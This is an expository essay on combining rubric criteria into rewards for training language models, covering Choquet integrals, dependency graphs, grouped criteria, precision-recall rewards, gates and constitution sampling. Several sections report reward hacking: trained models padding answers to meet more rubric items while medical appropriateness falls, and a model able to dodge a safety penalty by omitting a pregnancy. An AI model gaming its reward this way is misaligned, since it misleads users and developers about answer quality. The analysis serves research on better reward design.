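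So literature has the greatest overall importance, even though its single weight is the lowest and the school set out to favour science. Using the Shapley values as ordinary weights also ranks the three students C, A, B. A weighted sum that gives literature more weight can therefore produce the new ranking of these students without any interactions.

The interaction index applies the same averaging to pairs. Without literature, the interaction between mathematics and physics is 0.50 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.40. With literature in the set, adding either science raises the set's weight by 0.60 and adding both raises it by 0.70, so the interaction is 0.70 − 0.60 − 0.60 = −0.50. The index is the average of the two interactions, −0.45. The index for literature and either science is +0.10.

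The index runs from −1, where meeting either criterion is as good as meeting both, to +1, where meeting only one is worth nothing. In *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch and Roubens call criteria with a negative index redundant and those with a positive index complementary. "Redundant" can mislead here, since the hospital instruction and the heart attack warning would count as redundant although they differ in content. A negative index alone isn't enough to decide whether to merge two criteria.

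### How many numbers the data can support

A Choquet integral for n criteria uses a weight for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of criteria. The weights of the empty set and the full set are fixed at 0 and 1, which leaves 2ⁿ − 2 to choose. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) describes the model's main difficulty as finding these weights and giving them a meaning that a decision maker can use.

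The usual compromise allows only pairs of criteria to interact. For n criteria, it needs one number per criterion and one per pair, or n(n + 1)/2 in all. Fixing the total at 1 reduces this count by one.

| Criteria | Weighted sum | Pairs only | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 19 | 209 | 1,048,574 |

(All columns count free numbers after normalisation.)

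*Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) considers interactions between pairs of criteria sufficient for most practical applications. Grabisch and Roubens give an easily interpreted formula for this case. For each pair of substitutes, it multiplies the higher of the two ratings by the size of their interaction index. For each pair of complements, it does the same with the lower rating. It adds these products to a weighted sum of the individual ratings, in which each weight is the criterion's Shapley value minus half the total size of its interaction indices. With the Shapley values and interaction indices from the school example, the formula gives the three students scores of 13.8, 13.7 and 14.9, close to the full model's 13.9, 13.6 and 14.9.

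The Choquet integral is linear in the set weights, so they can be fitted by regression if someone has given overall scores to enough examples. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) describes how preferences and statements about importance also become linear constraints on the weights. But the examples may not determine every weight. The scores of students A, B and C don't depend on the weight for physics alone or the weight for mathematics and literature together, so even perfectly accurate overall scores for these three would leave both weights undetermined. Grabisch and Roubens warn that with too little data, the fitted weights are not unique and may be counterintuitive, with many close to 0 or 1. Even having more examples than unknown weights doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

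Random error makes interactions harder to estimate than single weights. Suppose responses are divided equally among the four combinations of two yes-or-no criteria, and their overall scores have independent errors. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect of one criterion then takes four times as many responses, because the interaction is a difference between two differences, each estimated from half the responses. If the criteria are highly correlated, it takes even more responses, because few meet one criterion without the other.

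The data are most likely to be sufficient for estimating interactions when the same few criteria apply to many cases, people have given those cases overall scores, and cases often meet some criteria but not others. A developer who rates every response on the same five qualities could plausibly estimate 14 numbers from several hundred scored responses. Rubrics with separate criteria for each prompt provide much less usable data. A HealthBench rubric has between 11 and 12 criteria on average. With 12, the pairs-only model has 77 free numbers, and data from one conversation are of little use for estimating those numbers for another conversation with different criteria. With yes-or-no checks, the full Choquet integral is a table that gives a value to each set of criteria a response might meet, so each scored response provides information about only one entry. For rubrics like these, someone has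 to set the interactions based on their understanding of the criteria.

### GEAR

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to identify how criteria depend on one another. Their method, GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), addresses cases where a plain sum awards points for a criterion even though the condition that makes those points appropriate is not met. For example, a response might get credit for concluding that low potassium is not the main cause of a patient's symptoms without explaining that the patient's potassium level was normal.

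Before training, Qwen3-8B takes each prompt and its rubric and labels each criterion as core, additional, a penalty or a condition for applicability. For pairs whose roles allow a dependency, it then determines whether one criterion, the parent, supports the other, the child. The resulting graph connects criteria with arrows, contains no loops and stays the same for every response to that prompt. On HealthBench, the average rubric has 10.9 arrows. Each arrow has one of three types, with a retention factor λ that sets how much of the child's credit remains if a response does not meet the parent.

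During training, a judge gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1, which GEAR interprets as the probability that the criterion is met. It works through the graph from parents to children and calculates an adjusted score q for each criterion. A criterion without parents keeps its original score. For a child with one parent,

q(child) = p(child) × [q(parent) + (1 − q(parent))·λ]

A child with several parents has one such bracket for each parent, and the brackets are multiplied together. If the judge gives the child a score of 0.9, the adjusted score depends on the parent as follows.

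| Type of dependency | λ | Adjusted score, parent at 0.1 | Adjusted score, parent at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Activation (the child applies only if the parent holds) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total positive weight. When λ = 1 everywhere, it is the ordinary weighted sum. When λ is below 1, a parent and child with positive weights become complements, because the child is worth more when the response also meets the parent.

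Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on medical conversations, writing tasks and legal cases. These are average scores across three benchmarks and three training runs:

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Weighted sum, with dependencies written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Same graph, all-or-nothing dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |
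| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the dependencies into the criteria without changing the sum achieved slightly more than half of GEAR's gain, which supports the older advice to rewrite the criteria first. All-or-nothing dependencies did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that such dependencies discard valid partial credit when the judge makes mistakes. GEAR also improved three existing training methods, including the explicit weighted sum from *Rubrics as Rewards*, by averages of 5.5 to 6.5 points.

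The benchmarks use ordinary rubric scoring, which sums the criteria and doesn't give less credit for unsupported successes. Under HealthBench's official protocol, for example, models trained with GEAR averaged 61.5 and those trained on the plain sum averaged 55.2. The higher score therefore can't come from the test making the same adjustment as GEAR. Perhaps the graph corrects some of the judge's errors. If a response fails to explain that the potassium level is normal, a verdict that it draws the right conclusion from that level is more likely to be wrong. The dependencies would then be useful evidence about the verdicts, whether or not they describe how value depends on several criteria.

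Some of the gain may also come from a general shift in weight. When the judge considered both parent and child met, GEAR kept only 27% of the child's credit on average. The figure was 65% in a smaller set of cases that people had labelled. GEAR therefore moves weight from dependent criteria to the ones they depend on, even when both are met. As with Grabisch's students, new fixed weights might achieve part of the same effect. A plain sum with lower weights on dependent criteria would test this, but the experiments don't include one.

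In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people chose GEAR's response over the plain sum's in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference. They were judging how well the responses fitted the rubric, and were not experts checking the facts.

The method depends on the quality of the graph. With randomly rewired arrows, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.6, slightly below its average with the plain sum. Two people checked 180 arrows and found that 91.7% were valid and that 87.3% of the valid ones had the right type. They didn't measure how many dependencies the model had missed, and a missing arrow leaves the false credit in place.

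Even an arrow that follows the instructions can do harm. The instructions to Qwen3-8B include an example in which "mentions the patient is pregnant" activates a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Suppose the penalty is 10 points and the judge is 95% sure that the response recommends such a drug. GEAR deducts 9.0 points if the judge is also 95% sure that the response mentions the pregnancy, but only 0.5 if the judge is 5% sure. A model could therefore avoid most of the penalty by never mentioning the pregnancy, even though the drug is just as dangerous. The penalty should depend on whether the patient is pregnant, which is a fact about the prompt.

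GEAR also can't represent substitutes, because meeting a parent never reduces the credit for its child. Lv and colleagues list alternative and compensatory criteria among the relations GEAR does not cover. With GEAR, the response that gives the patient with chest pain both warnings would still earn 9 points instead of 6.

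## What a model learns when it is trained on the sum

For the patient with chest pain, a plain sum gives 9 points to a response worth 6. This error affects a ranking only if such a response is among the options, but during training the model produces the options itself. If a second warning is easy to add and earns 4 points, later responses will include it more often, even though it adds only 1 point of value. The same happens with any other feature that the sum overvalues.

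Reward hacking occurs when a model's reward rises while its behaviour moves away from what the designers wanted. Two rival explanations of how this happens with rubrics are that adding up the scores lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one, and that the criteria mostly reward content and rarely forbid faults.

### A fixed price for every criterion

Let p1 to pn be the probabilities that a response meets each of n yes-or-no criteria. Leaving clipping aside, the expected reward is

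expected reward = (w1·p1 + w2·p2 + ... + wn·pn) ÷ total weight

Raising the probability of meeting a criterion by 0.1 adds a tenth of that criterion's share of the weight to the expected score, regardless of how hard the criterion is to meet or what else the response contains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same as a reminder to drink water. Almost any model can add the reminder, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack.

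A higher weight on the decision helps only if it more than makes up for the decision being harder to learn. Suppose the decision has a weight of 5 and the reminder a weight of 1. If a given amount of training can raise the chance of a correct decision by 0.02 or the chance of a reminder by 0.3, working on the decision adds 0.1 points to the expected score, while working on the reminder adds 0.3.

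To measure these incentives before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how each edit changed three rewards, in points out of 100. The first reward was the usual sum. The second put the same criteria into groups, and a response earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group. The third was ProRubric, the study's proposed method, which also rewrites the groups.

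| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If these effects are additive, removing a response's key advice and naming one more item raises its score by about 6 points under the sum but leaves it roughly unchanged under ProRubric.

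### Higher coverage and worse answers

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with GRPO, using rubrics of roughly 30 criteria each. They scored the trained model on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind of score that rubric training aims to raise. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. One criterion in this set is whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

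Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in every run. With the larger Qwen3-8B, it fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers repeated the 4B runs, saving intermediate versions, and found that most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The average answer became about four times as long. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both criteria.

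Several explanations other than the sum are possible, and the researchers tested them by changing one thing at a time.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, improved weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, moderate KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
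| Sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still be part of the cause. In another test, ProRubric and the sum both had a limit of 2,048 tokens. A judge that saw no rubric preferred ProRubric's medical answer in 83% of the pairs where it had a clear preference.

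The control with improved weights is the most relevant to anyone hoping to fix the sum rather than replace it. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave duplicates and formatting criteria a weight of zero, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness did not change. Double counting therefore doesn't seem to have caused the damage here, though removing duplicates from a rubric may still be worthwhile.

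A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. The strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but removed about two thirds of the gain in coverage. With the moderate penalty, ProRubric beat the sum on both measures, scoring 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate responses from the collection that supplied the medical rubrics. Appropriateness rose to 66.3. Each of these responses had the highest rubric score among six candidates, so using such a score to pick from a few responses did no comparable harm. The control is imperfect because imitation also teaches the model how another system writes. Still, for medical answers, imitation did better than ProRubric on appropriateness and about as well on coverage, though the model lost more than 5 points on a medical exam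 and on a general science test.

All three judges scored the trained model lower than the untrained one, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, comes from a different family of models than the judge that supplied the rewards. A model from the rewards judge's family recorded a drop of only 8.2 points. GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, gave the untrained model 33.7 and the trained one 14.4. DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna also compared the medical answers without a rubric. When they had a clear preference, DeepSeek chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time.

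### Criteria that must hold together

Grouping changes the incentive because a criterion no longer has a fixed price. If criteria in a group are met independently of one another, the chance of meeting the whole group is the product of their probabilities. Raising one probability therefore raises the expected reward at the rate

(group's weight ÷ total weight) × product of the other probabilities in the group

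Suppose ten criteria have equal weights and form two groups of five. In one group, the model meets four easy criteria 90% of the time and the critical one 10% of the time. Under the sum, the expected score rises at a rate of 0.1 with the chance of meeting any criterion. With grouping, the rate is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33, for the critical criterion and 0.5 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.04, for each easy one. Progress on the critical criterion therefore raises the expected score nine times as much as equal progress on an easy one. Grouping makes the criteria complements, in the sense used earlier for interactions.

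ProRubric applies this idea to whole phases of a medical consultation. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five dimensions, such as ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, and adds a failure clause naming something that makes the answer fail that dimension, such as delaying urgent care. Each dimension's weight is the sum of the weights of its criteria.

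Most of the benefit came from the grouping. Without most of the failure clauses, ProRubric still scored 34.5 for appropriateness. A version with partial credit for each dimension scored 36.3, so an all-or-nothing rule isn't essential either. The training runs provide little direct support for the derivative. It implies that nearly complete dimensions should be completed first, and they were, but the same happened under the plain sum.

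ProRubric reduces, but does not remove, the model's ability to compensate for failing one dimension by doing well on another. After ProRubric training, the model's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, and its appropriateness score of 36.8 was 17.3 points lower. Part of the untrained model's lead comes from its short, cautious answers, which omit much of what the rubrics require. Of the two judges that saw no rubric, DeepSeek preferred the ProRubric model overall and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one.

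No clinicians rated the trained models' answers. On existing HealthBench data, DeepSeek's verdicts had an agreement score of 0.62 with physicians' verdicts, close to the average physician's 0.65, but agreement was lower on complex responses. DeepSeek also wrote ProRubric's dimensions, although using another model's dimensions changed appropriateness by less than 2 points.

### Items that reward content and items that forbid faults

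It is much easier for a rubric to list facts that should appear in an answer than to list every way the answer might mislead or ramble. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Items that require a claim to be true or forbid something had 8.6%. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%.

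In a medical run with an accurate judge, training moved the model toward what the weights favored. The share of items rewarding content that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for items forbidding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three leading models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they could not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

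Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link with unbalanced rubrics as correlational, since they didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric for comparison. Gunjal and colleagues had tried the reverse by removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect their model-written pitfalls were too vague to catch real errors. The HealthBench score also mostly rewards content, so it might not have reflected the harm.

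Judging errors add to the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the medical criteria that each version of the model was newly credited with meeting. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, the share of these credits that all three leading models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a more accurate judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to accept a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Grouping combines many small criteria into a few multi-part ones, so it may need a more accurate judge than summing does.

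An October 2026 remedy adds the missing side of the score. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat rubric coverage as recall, the share of the desired content that a response includes. They pair it with precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Their reward, called FORK, is

(1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

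When β is 1, this is the ordinary harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two numbers. A recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

A language model matches sentences to criteria to decide which sentences are necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its matching sentences share equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold. If five sentences make the same point and match the same criterion, each gets 0.2 from it. This limits repetition within a response much as a category budget limits duplicate criteria.

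Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with several attempts to repair the sum, using Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts. GPT-5.4 made all the judgements below.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against the untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | n/a | 2,432 |
| Sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Sum, with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
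| Sum, more weight on fault-forbidding items | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Sum, with new criteria written during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They may have failed because they were yes-or-no checks. A long answer nearly always contains something unnecessary, so most responses in a group would fail together and the criterion would stop affecting the advantages. Precision falls a little with each useless sentence, so it can still differ between long answers.

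FORK lost about 3 points of recall in this comparison. With β at 1.25, which gives recall more influence, recall was 35.8 and precision was 49.0, so the model covered as much of the rubric as it did when trained on the sum, with far less padding. It also met 42.9% of the items that forbid faults, compared with 40.4% for the untrained model and 37.2% after training on the sum.

### Poor criteria or poor aggregation

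The case for blaming the aggregation rests on changes that left the criteria alone. Grouping raised appropriateness by 8.9 points without altering a word, while better weights within the sum did nothing. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also contains some of the best evidence for blaming the criteria. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. These are the resulting appropriateness scores:

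| Aggregation | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall mark | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion gained 8.2 points under the sum, nearly as much as grouping did. Replacing the sum with one overall mark gained 10.7 points, and making both changes gained 18.1, close to the total of the separate gains. The choice of criteria and the way they are combined therefore seem to be separate problems of similar size. Even with both changes, appropriateness was 10 points below the untrained model's.

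An ordinary extra criterion would probably achieve less than this one. The added criterion covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria, so training on it comes close to training for the test. It also had a large weight, equal to that of an average ProRubric dimension, or between a sixth and a third of the new total.

The changes to aggregation may also have introduced new criteria unnoticed. In the editing experiment, adding a needless test lowered the overall mark by 4.5 points, although no criterion forbade it. A judge that reads the whole list seems to apply its own standards as well. This objection applies less to the grouped version, but the judge still gave only one verdict per group. A stricter experiment would have the judge check each criterion separately and then combine the verdicts by formula.

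Ryu and colleagues provide another way to tell the explanations apart. They trained one model on the simple average of recall and precision, which is a weighted sum. They then scored each trained model by the harmonic mean of recall and precision, averaged over responses.

| Training reward | Average harmonic mean |
|---|---|
| Recall only (the usual sum) | 26.4 |
| Average of recall and precision | 32.8 |
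| Harmonic mean of recall and precision | 37.5 |

Measuring precision raised the score by 6.4 points, and combining precision and recall with a harmonic mean instead of a sum raised it by another 4.7. The second figure probably somewhat overstates the benefit of the harmonic mean, because the test used the same formula as the reward. The sum of precision and recall did much better than the usual sum, but it let high precision make up for low recall, and recall fell to 26.2.

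Other subjects complicate both explanations. On four general criteria, training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Yet the writing reward also gave a lot of credit for material nobody had asked for. The researchers suggest that the writing models may have worked this material into the text instead of tacking it on, but they leave the question open. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten dimensions recovered 7.5.

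The most plausible explanation combines the two. When no criterion forbids padding, a response loses no points for it and gains points for each item the padding happens to mention. Fixing either the criteria or the sum reduces the damage. It is unclear how common the problem is, because the medical experiments in all three studies trained on rubrics from RubricHub, a collection written by language models.

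### Vetoes, gates and a single overall mark

A veto goes further than grouping by cancelling credit earned elsewhere. A gated reward limits this power to a few essential criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images:

reward = gate × (w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wn·sn)

Each s is a score between 0 and 1. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. A separate gate cancels the reward for faults such as endless repetition. In the haemophilia case, a gate on the emergency criterion would have given the response a reward of 0, however precise its dose.

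Models trained this way on three sets of training data averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks. Models rewarded only for a correct final answer averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The gain can't be credited to the gate, because the new method also added rubrics and a different way of checking them.

The gate can also be harsher than it looks, because Yu and colleagues first stretch the scores on each criterion to make differences within a group of responses stand out. If the scores on an essential criterion range from 0.90 to 0.99 and the pass mark is 0.5, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.5 and anything below 0.99 falls below 1. A response that scores slightly below the best on two such criteria then loses its whole reward.

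A model has little to learn from when too many criteria can each veto a response. Suppose it meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently. It meets all 30 criteria in only 4% of responses, so in a group of eight, all eight fail about 71% of the time and the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. With five criteria, all eight responses get the same result less than 2% of the time. This may explain why the veto and minimum-score rules did badly in the Focal Reward experiments and why GEAR's all-or-nothing dependencies did worse than a plain sum.

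When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single dimension, about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards. The model still did better than when it was trained on the sum, scoring 36.9 for appropriateness and 33.5 for coverage. But the judge read one rewritten description of a good answer, which is more forgiving than checking 30 items and requiring all of them.

A single overall mark, the implicit aggregation that beat the sum for Gunjal and colleagues, also avoids compensation, because the judge can give a low mark to a response that misses the main point, however many small criteria it meets. In the medical experiments with Qwen3-8B, this method scored 47.6 for appropriateness, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. The judge still needs the rubric. In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on marks from 1 to 10 scored 35.9%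 on HealthBench when the judge had a detailed rubric and 23.9% when it had none.

A single preference that combines several criteria carries less information about which content is missing, and the FORK comparison shows a possible effect of this. For the overall-preference reward, a judge considered coverage, necessity and correctness together and chose between the new response and the untrained model's. The model trained on this reward won almost as often as the model trained with FORK, but its recall was 5 points lower.

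Developers also can't see how a judge arrives at an overall mark, or be sure that it treats the same failure alike in two responses. With a gate, they decide publicly and in advance how a failure will be treated. A gate therefore suits a few failures that are serious and easy to check, such as failing to send someone with a heart attack to hospital. An overall mark is better for the many considerations whose importance depends on the case. Developers can also combine the two, using a gate for the serious failures and an overall mark for everything else, although none of these experiments tested this.

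### What linear weights cannot select

Weighted sums have a further limit that better criteria and perfect judges wouldn't remove. Suppose a model can write three responses, with accuracy and clarity ratings of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Let accuracy have weight w and clarity 1 − w.

| Response | Weighted sum | Sum of square roots | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10w | 3.2 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
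| (0, 10) | 10 − 10w | 3.2 | 0 |

One of the two weights must be at least 0.5, so one of the extreme responses always scores at least 5. No choice of weights puts the balanced response first, even though neither extreme response beats it on both criteria. Adjusting the weights would only switch the model from one extreme to the other.

The sum of square roots selects the balanced response, just as a curve helped in the earlier split of effort between accuracy and clarity. A weighted sum can't select it, because it lies below the line between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5). If its ratings were (6, 6), equal weights would select it. In general, non-negative weights can rank an option first, or joint first, only if no mixture of the other options is better on every criterion.

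A language model can mix responses because it chooses its words partly at random. If it gives the two extreme responses equally often, its average ratings are (5, 5), better than (4, 4) on both criteria. If only averages matter, the balanced response is a poor choice, and it doesn't matter that no linear weights favor it. Every mixture whose averages can't both be improved is then optimal for some set of weights.

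Those weights may still not produce the mixture. With equal weights, both extreme responses score 5, so giving only accurate responses scores the same on average as alternating between the two. Once the balanced response has disappeared, every response in a group gets the same reward, so training doesn't push the model towards an even split. With any other weights, training favours one extreme. A KL penalty keeps some of the original model's variety, but the proportions then depend on how often that model gave each response.

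Whether it is enough to compare averages depends on what the criteria represent. If the two ratings are the benefits to two groups of users, alternating gives each group an average of 5 instead of 4, and both may prefer it. If the ratings are accuracy and clarity, alternating gives half the readers a correct answer they can't follow and the other half a clear answer that is wrong, which is the mixed coin toss from the test of additive independence.

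A developer who wants balance within each response has to apply the non-linear score before averaging. If the developer averages the two ratings across responses first and then takes the lower average, the alternating model scores 5 and looks better than a model that always gives the balanced response, which scores 4. If the developer takes the lower rating of each response first and then averages, the alternating model scores 0 and the balanced one still scores 4.

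## Whether written constitutions have the same problems

Repeating an idea in a written constitution may give it more influence, even if the constitution doesn't assign points. The effect depends on whether a developer applies one principle at a time, converts the principles into a weighted score, or has a model weigh all of them together.

### One principle for each comparison

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the original method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). A model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. For each pair, a second model, the feedback model, read both responses and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. It then gave the probability that each response was the better one by that principle. These probabilities became the labels for training a preference model (a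 type of reward model), which supplied part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

No one adds anything up within a comparison, because only one principle applies to it. But the preference model never sees which principle produced a label, so over many similar comparisons it learns the average:

average label for A = f1·p1 + f2·p2 + ... + fn·pn

Here pi is the probability that principle i favours response A, and fi is how often that principle comes up. This is a weighted sum with the frequencies as weights. If 5 of the 16 principles restate one idea, that idea governs 5/16 of the comparisons, or about 31%. If the list stated it once, among 12 principles, it would govern about 8%.

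The extra frequency matters only when the principles give A different probabilities. If they all give A a probability of 0.8, the average is 0.8 whatever the frequencies. Suppose instead that the repeated idea gives A a probability of 0.9, while each of the other 11 principles gives it 0.4.

| List | Comparisons the idea governs | Average label for A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
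| 16 principles, five of them restating the idea | 31% | 0.56 | +0.23 |
| 12 principles, with the idea stated once | 8% | 0.44 | −0.23 |

The last column assumes that the preference model fits the averages exactly, so the difference in scores is the log-odds of the average label. The repetition reverses the preference. In general, the average label moves by the change in frequency times the disagreement. Here that is 0.23 × 0.5, or about 0.11.

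The published list is quite repetitive. Of its 16 principles for comparing responses, 11 use the words "harmless" or "less harmful", and two of those call for the same most helpful, honest and harmless response. Three contain warnings against sounding preachy, condescending or over-reactive. All 11 would probably lead to the same choice when one response explains how to rob a house and the other declines to. They may conflict with the warnings when one response is a stern lecture and the other is friendlier but slightly riskier.

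Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurances to most answers. Rewriting some principles to discourage over-reaction seemed to help. But the rewriting changed both what the principles called for and how often they called for it, and the researchers judged the improvement only by reading responses.

### How sampling differs from a sum of scores

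Averaging probabilities limits how much any one principle can affect the result. Suppose one of 16 principles gives A a probability of 0.99 and the other 15 each give it 0.45. The average is 0.48, so B scores higher. If a developer added up the log-odds instead, as in the judge scores with unequal gains, the first principle would contribute 4.6 and the others about −3.0 in total, so A would win.

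Averaging protects against one overconfident verdict, but it also means that a serious fault only one principle would catch can't move the average by more than 1/16. Stating a vital principle several times is then a crude way to deliberately give it more weight.

In one variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, because the model being trained otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. With that limit, almost every verdict counts equally, so the result depends more on the number of restatements and less on the feedback model's confidence.

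Drawing principles one at a time also ignores how they interact. Suppose half the comparisons are judged on which response names the right drug and half on which gives the right dose. A response with the right drug at the wrong dose then ties with one that gives the right dose of the wrong drug, although the second is worthless. A principle that mentions both drug and dose would avoid this, since the feedback model could evaluate them together.

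Repetition works differently in an earlier stage of the method, in which the model criticises and revises its own responses. This stage has a separate list of 16 principles, many of which Bai and colleagues describe as quite similar. The model revises each response four times and draws a principle at random each time. If five principles restate one idea, the chance that at least one revision uses it is 1 − (11/16)⁴, or 78%. If four of those five are removed, leaving 12 principles, the chance is 29%. Further uses probably add little, though, because the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

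Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in this stage and found no significant effect on how harmless the revised responses were. One would expect this if the principles mostly agree. But the result doesn't cover the comparison labels, and the experiment varied the number of principles rather than how much they overlapped.

### Duplicate statements from the public

How often a principle appears became a practical question once members of the public started writing the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements, 275 remained.

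To choose among these statements, the researchers used the votes to sort people into two opinion groups, estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 90% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.54, below the cut-off of about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of such methods, describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

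 That description understates what the multiplication does, because a large group can't carry a statement that a smaller group mostly rejects.

Several of the selected statements still made the same point. Three researchers independently merged them and then settled their differences, to avoid "arbitrarily upweighting" an idea because several people happened to submit it. For example, they combined a statement about thoughtful, truthful answers and another about providing information honestly into a single principle. Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which the study used for comparison, had not been merged in this way, and it contains the word "harmless" six times.

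Fu and colleagues' argument that agreement signals importance is weaker here, because the votes measure agreement directly. But the votes decided only which statements made the list. The researchers considered drawing principles in proportion to their support and chose not to, so a statement that nearly everyone endorsed was drawn no more often than one that barely passed.

Merging also equalises principles rather than ideas. When one principle asks for thoughtfulness, truthfulness and honesty, the three share its draws, while an idea with its own principle gets all of that principle's draws. How much each of the three counts depends on the feedback model.

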